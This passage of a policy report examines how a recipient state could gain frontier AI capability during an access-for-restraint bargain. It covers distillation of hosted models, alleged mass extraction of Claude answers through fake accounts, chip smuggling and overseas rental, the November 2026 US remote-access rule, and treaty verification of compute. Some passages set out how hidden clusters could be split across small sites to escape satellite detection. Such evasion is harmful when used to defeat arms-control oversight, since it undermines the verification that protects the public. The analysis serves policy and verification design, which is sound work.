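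Copying helps a follower keep pace. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, about seven months after its release and before DeepMind had published the details. But copying takes time even when the method is obvious. If a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a laboratory four months behind has had only one month to work out what its rival did. That seems too little for most advances, so a four-month lag suggests that followers either find many methods independently or take something more directly from the leading models.

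### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a laboratory sends a strong model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the original technique, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Outsiders who use a hosted model usually see only the words it produces, but a student model can still learn a lot from those words.

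Research agents add labour, whereas distillation reduces the compute the recipient needs to train a model of a given ability. Distillation is also harder to undo. A provider can stop the agents by ending hosted access, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given or remove their effect from a model the recipient has trained on them.

DeepSeek needed little data to distil its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. A distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept most of R1's mathematical ability but much less of its scientific knowledge. It scored 92.8% on a set of maths problems and 49.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97.3% and 71.5%.

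How much compute distillation saves therefore depends on which skills the recipient wants. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for the maths score by more than a hundredfold in this case, but only several-fold for the science questions. Across a broad range of skills, it tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. That would be enough to explain much of the surprisingly short Chinese lag. It also suggests that distillation is most worrying when a single narrow skill would be dangerous.

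Distillation has limits as well. Student models much smaller than the teacher lose many of its abilities, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and the recipient has to supply that compute. Distillation cannot give a recipient abilities that the teacher lacks, so it helps most in reaching a danger level that the shared model has already passed.

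### Whether distillation saves experiments

A recipient gains more from distillation if it replaces experiments than if it replaces only part of the final training run. In the illustrative case, a dangerous model takes 500,000 chip-years to build, of which 450,000 go to experiments. If distillation cuts the compute for the final run to a third and changes nothing else, the project still takes about 467,000 chip-years, far more than the 300,000 the recipient has. If it also cuts the compute for experiments to a third, the total falls to about 167,000, and the recipient finishes in 20 months.

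A laboratory that learns from its rivals' models should need fewer experiments and so devote more of its research compute to final training runs. Figures that two Chinese companies published before going public in January 2026 allow a partial test of this prediction. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares them with an estimate for OpenAI.

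| Company | Yearly spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, unlike Z.ai, but its higher share may have another cause, because about 40% of its training compute went to a single video model. Without its video models, the share is about 12%. That probably understates the figure, because Denain and Wu could not exclude the research behind those models. They call the evidence inconclusive. They also measured spending, and experiments often leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the computing work than of the spending.

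Both companies still used more than three quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. This supports the first premise even for laboratories that can learn from the leaders. It is less reassuring about research agents, which save compute mainly on experiments. If Opus 5.5 reduced the compute needed for experiments by a factor of 3.9 relative to GLM 5.3, as in the earlier calculation, the dangerous model would take about 174,000 chip-years with Z.ai's split and 212,000 with MiniMax's. The recipient would have enough compute for either. But some of the compute outside final runs goes to generating training data and to models that the companies never release, and better experiments may not reduce that part.

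### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model, The Insider reports. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of these exchanges and MiniMax for over 13 million, according to Denain and Wu, which leaves only a small share for DeepSeek.

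These numbers are large compared with what distillation seems to require. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. But the exchange counts are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how many answers the companies trained on or how much their models improved.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

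The sharpest dispute followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He also alleged that the company had obtained restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Moonshot had not replied when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The Insider notes that Beijing had earlier called similar accusations groundless.

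Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because a model could learn the habit from Claude's writing that other people have posted online. Denain and Wu make this point about an earlier Z.ai model that behaved the same way.

The researchers in Shen's report say the distillation claims lack evidence. The timing may also be a problem, because Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, but a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May. Nobody has confirmed this, and even if it is true, Moonshot could have added answers from Fable late in training or distilled earlier Claude models.

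The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the accusation in the fact that K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary programming. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of this skill to learn from. If this explains the gap, a provider could share a model widely and still keep its most dangerous skills out of a recipient's training data.

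GLM-5.2 is a reason to be cautious about blaming filters for K3's weakness at cyberattacks. If Graphistry is right that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from American models, the same filters should have left it especially weak at them, yet CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. K3 may simply be weak because Moonshot has not yet caught up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which gave AISI some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, in April 2026.

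### How a recipient's position would differ

Chinese laboratories had some access to American models throughout, whether or not every accusation is true. Their record therefore shows what laboratories can do with few chips and partial access, not the effect of the chip shortage alone. They might have fallen much further behind with no access, as Anthropic expects, or come closer with the open, plentiful access that a bargain trading access for restraint could provide.

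Official access to a provider's models adds less than it seems to if the recipient already obtains millions of answers from them without permission. The uplift from a bargain could still be large if the provider shared a model it had kept from the public, or let the recipient run far more research agents than ordinary accounts allow.

None of these laboratories had promised restraint, either. They trained the best models they could, published many of them, and used the results to raise money. A recipient that kept its promise would do much less, and one that broke it would have to hide its experiments and training runs, which would probably slow it down. The Chinese record is therefore a better guide to what a recipient could do after openly leaving an agreement than to what it would do while the agreement lasted.

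It is also uncertain how much compute Chinese laboratories used to achieve these results. If they had more chips than the spending figures suggest, they needed less help from better methods or distillation to stay close, and limited compute looks like a stronger safeguard. But it would also be harder for a provider to know how many chips a recipient can use. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax does all its research on rented machines and that Z.ai seems to rely mainly on them. A provider that counted only the chips these two companies own would probably have missed most of the compute they used.

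## Compute that the recipient obtains by smuggling, purchase or rental

Premise 4 assumes that the recipient's stock of chips is limited. If the recipient can get more chips during the agreement, it can do more research. China is the obvious test case because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022, and several organisations have tried to estimate how many it obtained anyway.

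The recipient keeps the chips on its own territory, however it acquired them. It may also rent compute in other countries, where the owner of the chips can end the lease and governments can forbid the rental. An experiment gives the same result on either set of chips, so a provider has to count both, but the recipient can rely on its own chips for longer.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. At the upper end, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's AI compute.

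Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the compute smuggled into China, one from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and one from sales in China. For the supply-side estimate, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. For the demand-side estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. It gave every uncertain quantity a range and ran a simulation that drew from these ranges many times. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the supply side and about 700,000 for the demand side.

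Most of the uncertainty on the supply side comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but its range is 10% to 80%. The same amount of detected smuggling implies a total eight times larger if the detection rate is 10% than if it is 80%.

The range for the combined estimate may still be too narrow. Its lower end is 290,000, although the separate estimates start at 180,000 and 230,000. Epoch AI averaged the two, which lets their random errors partly cancel out but does not help if both err in the same direction. Some of the same chips are probably counted in both estimates, and the demand-side estimate draws on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents,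 but he also started from the CNAS figure, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it seems.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts about 111,000 more from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Courts have not settled either case, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The firmest evidence is a plea agreement in the prosecution of a company called Hao Global, which established that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China.

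Some smaller transactions appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached China or Hong Kong through other countries between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's figures, that sum would buy roughly 540 chips. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because it included only chips that the documents named.

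Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

The controls have made chips scarce in China but haven't stopped smuggling. Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents would be about 7% of the world's stock. But Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 for 2024 to 480,000 for 2025, partly because tighter US rules in April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle. A provider that counted China's chips at the end of 2024 would have missed most of the smuggled ones. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue, because the authorities have recently disrupted several large smuggling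 operations.

### Licensed purchases and domestic production

The provider's own government can also enlarge the recipient's stock by allowing sales. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older data-centre chip. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,000 H200s and equivalent AMD chips, out of 3.4 million chips that companies had requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 counts the same as an H100 under US export rules, so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

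Few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very small. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Beijing had been blocking H200 imports to protect its own chip industry. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of revenue from H200s in China in the three months to October. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

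This route is the easiest for an American provider to observe, but it's hard to predict because both governments changed course within a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so delivering every approved chip would have increased its stock by more than 40%. The official limit also grows with the American market, because under the licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China may reach half the number shipped to US customers.

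Other purchases could also add compute. According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a new Nvidia graphics card. At list prices, the orders would cost more than $35 billion. How much the cards would help with frontier research depends on how well they work together in large clusters.

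Domestic production is harder for a provider to stop. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, plans to produce about 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. If each chip were half as powerful as an H100, they would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025. If each matched an H100, they would add about 750,000.

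Huawei could increase production during an agreement. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, found that Huawei relied on stockpiled silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024 and 2025, but expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to take over. US controls on chip-making equipment still limit the quantity and quality of Chinese chips, and the Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind in making the best ones. But DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware. If DeepSeek succeeds, a provider could no longer assume that Chinese chips are useful only for less demanding work.

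### Why rental escaped the controls

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. When a Beijing laboratory rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and the laboratory receives only the results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had therefore advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

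In late 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's operations in other countries. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that this requirement remained in force throughout. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly mention supplying computing power as a service. So a Chinese company needed a licence to have its own H200s in Malaysia, but could apparently rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator without one.

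Chinese companies made full use of the difference. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, described their five- to seven-year contracts for computing power in Southeast Asia. It called such arrangements perfectly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rental supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. The share rises to a third when counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The rented compute was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

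ChinaTalk presents these numbers as illustrative, and they are hard to reconcile with other estimates. In April, before it adopted a new model, it put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese compute. If 1.2 million is a fifth of Chinese compute, the total is about 6 million, three times what Epoch AI's figures imply for chips in China eleven months earlier. Rental, smuggling and new Huawei chips explain only part of that difference, so the two organisations probably also count or rate chips differently.

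Cloud providers could supply better data, but until recently they did not have to. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that they had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the US government. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that providers headquartered in the United States hold 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. China's total could therefore rise substantially if it rented even a small share of those providers' compute.

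### Megaspeed and Moonshot

It can be hard to tell whether a company is renting out chips or smuggling them. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 in its smuggling estimate as possible diversions. Under the rules as BIS then explained them, chips that stayed in Malaysia could have legally served Chinese customers, but moving them to China would have broken the rules.

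The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore and Malaysia are making separate enquiries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

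The length of the case matters more here than its outcome. About two years after Commerce opened it, the public still does not know where the missing chips are. A provider that suspected diversion in the first year of a three-year agreement could easily still be waiting for an answer when the agreement ended.

Moonshot's rental contracts show how much a laboratory will pay when it is short of chips. In August 2026, weeks after the White House accused it of using restricted chips in Thailand, the company agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The Standard, relaying a Bloomberg report on documents filed with Beijing regulators, valued the contracts at 432 million yuan. The rent per server was about 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. At the usual eight chips per server, the contracts covered only 256 chips.

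Moonshot also looked for much larger clusters in Europe, according to a CNBC report relayed by Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). CNBC's four unnamed sources described talks about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300. A cluster of 8,000 B200s, which are slightly older, would equal about 18,000 H100s. None of the sources knew of a completed deal, and Moonshot did not respond to CNBC's questions.

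Operators ask Chinese customers to pay more upfront because a government might later ban the arrangement. One proposal in the European talks was for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than other customers. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) says the company reportedly agreed to pay about half of that contract in advance, compared with a typical 15%. These terms suggest that compute is scarce for Chinese laboratories, which supports premise 4, but also that a laboratory with enough money can overcome some of the shortage.

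Two of CNBC's sources said that Moonshot mainly wanted the European chips to serve its users, not to train models. This would still help its research, because a laboratory that moves its customers' requests to rented chips can use the chips at home for experiments. A ban that covers only renting compute for training would therefore leave a laboratory with a large part of the benefit of renting.

### The rule of November 2026

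On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the start date as 19 November, when the rule was scheduled for publication, and ChinaTalk also dates it to the 19th. Some news reports said it took effect immediately.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies with Chinese parents and companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS measures a chip by its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 223 B300s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Moonshot's small August lease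 would probably exceed it.

Suppliers must find out whether the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule can therefore cover chips that an operator installed years ago.

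Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot withdrew from the Indonesian contract, according to The Information's sources, and bankers began to reconsider financing for a Singapore company that planned to supply ByteDance with Nvidia compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of excess capacity in the region. According to ChinaTalk, informal pressure had already worked once, in early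 November, when Oracle, after objections from US officials, dropped a deal that would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years.

ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay the growth of China's frontier compute. In its model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the essay's title would mean stopping roughly half. ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about how much rental the rule will reach.

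Several gaps could reduce that share. The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might move its lease from Johor to Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content, could also be large if BIS interprets it generously. The operator with the two biggest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and has not said which factors it will consider. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already exploring access through local entities without obvious links to China, though they thought it would be risky and unlikely to yield large enough clusters.

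The rule's legal basis is uncertain as well. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already covered rental. If a court prefers the bureau's earlier interpretation, an American provider could be partway through an agreement when it loses its main legal means of stopping rental.

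An access-for-restraint bargain might need a licence. Jones Day notes that the rule also applies to remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A provider that hosted its model for a Chinese recipient in a foreign data centre could therefore fall under the rule, though hosting the model in the United States would apparently avoid this.

### Scale, speed and reversibility

The table compares the ways China can obtain compute. The last column assumes that the provider is the US government or has its support, because a laboratory acting alone cannot control exports.

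| Source of compute | Scale | Speed | Power to stop it during an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | About 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, on Epoch AI's median | Continuous, but investigations can take years | Can reduce new shipments, but cannot recover chips in China |
| Licensed sales | 879,000 chips approved; about 96,000 sold in the quarter to October 2026, at $25,000 each | Months, once both governments agree | Can stop new sales, but cannot recover chips in China |
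| Huawei production | About 750,000 chips planned for 2026 | Expansion takes years | Can only slow it, through controls on equipment |
| Rental abroad | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, on ChinaTalk's estimate | Almost immediate if the data centre already exists | Can stop much of it within months if operators comply |

Rental seems to be the largest source of compute that a provider could still take away. It would also be the easiest for a recipient to expand suddenly, because somebody else has already bought and installed the chips. Smuggling and purchase leave the chips with the recipient. A provider that discovered a large smuggling operation in the second year could prevent further deliveries, but it would have to permanently raise its estimate of the recipient's stock.

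By contrast, a recipient that is an American ally could usually buy chips openly, so its stock would be limited only if the agreement capped it.

### Undeclared chips in the illustrative case

The illustrative recipient's 100,000 declared chips give it 300,000 chip-years over three years, 200,000 fewer than a model above the danger level requires. If methods do not improve, about 67,000 undeclared chips held from the start would make up the difference. The chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, would be more than enough.

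That comparison exaggerates the danger in China's case, because China is much bigger than the illustrative recipient. But smuggling could still be large enough relative to China's size. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own production at the end of 2025, adding two thirds would take 800,000 more, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

The table shows several possible additions to the recipient's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that a third of China's compute is smuggled, which corresponds to 50,000 undeclared chips here. The top of its range corresponds to about 133,000. The 67,000 chips that would just close the gap appear twice, as a permanent addition and as a one-year lease.

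| Undeclared chips | Chip-years over three years | Danger level reached, methods unchanged | Danger level reached, efficiency tripling yearly | Provider's advantage in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | Not during the agreement | 20 months | 10 to 1 |
| 50,000 throughout | 450,000 | Not during the agreement | 17 months | 6.7 to 1 |
| 67,000 throughout | 500,000 | 36 months | 16 months | 6 to 1 |
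| 133,000 throughout | 700,000 | 26 months | 13 months | 4.3 to 1 |
| 67,000 rented, cut off after a year | 367,000 | Not during the agreement | 18 months | 6 to 1, then 10 to 1 |

Undeclared chips make the biggest difference if methods do not improve, because they then determine whether the recipient can build the dangerous model at all. If efficiency triples every year, the recipient crosses the danger level even without the extra chips, which bring the date forward by two to seven months. A provider that cares mainly about its lead would have more than four times as many chips as the recipient even after the largest addition in the table.

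A shared model makes each undeclared chip more valuable. With Opus 5.5 planning the experiments, the declared chips alone could finish the project in 20 months, as calculated earlier. Another 50,000 undeclared chips would shorten that to 13 months, even with no other improvement in methods.

When the extra chips arrive also matters. Suppose the recipient keeps its promise for two years, then breaks the agreement and starts the dangerous project. With unchanged methods and no help from the shared model, its own chips would supply only 100,000 of the required 500,000 chip-years in the final year, so it would need another 400,000 chips at once. Smugglers would struggle to deliver that many in a few weeks, since Epoch AI's median estimate for all of China in 2025 is 480,000. The recipient could in principle rent them if enough capacity were free, but such a large, sudden order would be hard to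 hide, and the provider could still try to have the leases cancelled.

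## Measuring a country's compute

Under premise 4, the provider has to know how much compute the recipient has. Smuggling and rental make that harder because they add undeclared chips. Even with a complete list of the recipient's chips, the provider would still have to guess how much AI research the chips are used for.

### Four quantities an agreement could measure

An agreement could track the chips the recipient owns, the chips installed at sites it has declared, the operations those chips perform, or the operations it spends on AI research.

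Ownership is the easiest of these to establish, because advanced chips are expensive and their sales leave records. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more, but sales records often don't show which building the chips are in.

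Even if the provider knows where a chip is, it needs continuous measurements from the site instead of an occasional count, because the chip may be running at full speed, waiting for data or sitting idle. Compute used for research is even harder to measure, because the same chip can answer customers' requests by day and run experiments at night. To tell these uses apart, the provider has to learn something about the code and data on the chip, which are among the recipient's most valuable secrets.

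But the safeguard depends on how much compute the recipient uses for research. Suppose the recipient in the illustrative case uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers and 60,000 for research. If it starts serving those customers from rented chips abroad, its research compute rises by two thirds, while the number of chips it owns and the number at declared sites stay the same. The total operations at those sites might not change either.

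The easier counts can still set an upper limit on the compute a recipient uses for research, since it cannot do research on more chips than it has. But the limit holds only if the count includes rented and hidden chips.

### Following chips from the factory

New advanced AI chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. TSMC does almost all the advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be technically sufficient to track every new chip from fabrication to a monitored site and halt production at any factory that couldn't be tracked. They do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles. In China's case, the provider would also need access to Huawei's supply chain.

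Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI did not trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Sales records alone therefore can't rule out a hidden cluster about ten times the size of the illustrative recipient's entire declared stock.

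Records also go out of date when a buyer resells its chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction. Sampling is good at detecting large diversions. If 1% of the recorded chips had gone missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing. Sampling from the records can't detect chips that were never recorded.

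A remote location check could reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. The check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in or what it is doing.

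It also requires chips that can respond. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that owners could decline to update their chips' built-in software. If a chip that is supposed to respond doesn't, the provider has good reason to inspect, but the provider learns nothing when an older or smuggled chip fails to respond.

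### Declared sites and hidden ones

A paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains a full draft treaty with detailed rules for counting chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would use the treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, a much more ambitious aim than an access-for-restraint bargain has. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site.

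Each country would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days after the treaty takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body certified their destruction, so a country could not report chips as broken and then use them elsewhere.

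Inspectors could compare the register with the racks and leave tamper-evident cameras behind. Baker and colleagues would also adopt a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. These methods should give an accurate count at declared sites.

For other sites, the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections, in which a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

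Someone also has to suspect a particular building first. Satellites can help identify one because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard those sites are to find.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Visible cooling | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
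| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Quite difficult below this size |

Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents on a test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

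Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts but may not know that it comes from a data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. A state could also keep the load out of utility records by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

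The same source estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did a year earlier. If that continues, a new 10-megawatt site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents by the end of a three-year agreement, so the amount of compute that can go undetected by satellites would grow fourfold.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They call the evidence on concealment very uncertain. For instance, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) was the first serious investigation of whether underwater data centres are detectable.

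A recipient could also divide its hidden chips among several sites. In the illustrative case, seven sites of just under 10,000 chips each would hold the 67,000 that bring a dangerous model within reach. Splitting a large training run across sites is harder than running it in one place, but most experiments are small enough to run at a single site.

Human sources may reveal computing resources that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the methods closest to ready, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates gathering intelligence from human sources as highly feasible in under a year. A large project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

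However, Baker and colleagues expect these methods to weaken as AI takes over research work. A provider that supplies research agents under the agreement would add to this problem, because each agent that replaces an engineer removes a possible informant. But the recipient would still need people to build and maintain a hidden site, and the provider could monitor the agents it hosts.

### Recording what the chips do

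Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways of measuring use, one of which relies on the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved basic software, which could then sign a record of every job, including its code and data. These records could show exactly how much research a chip did, but only if its owner could not tamper with them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features.

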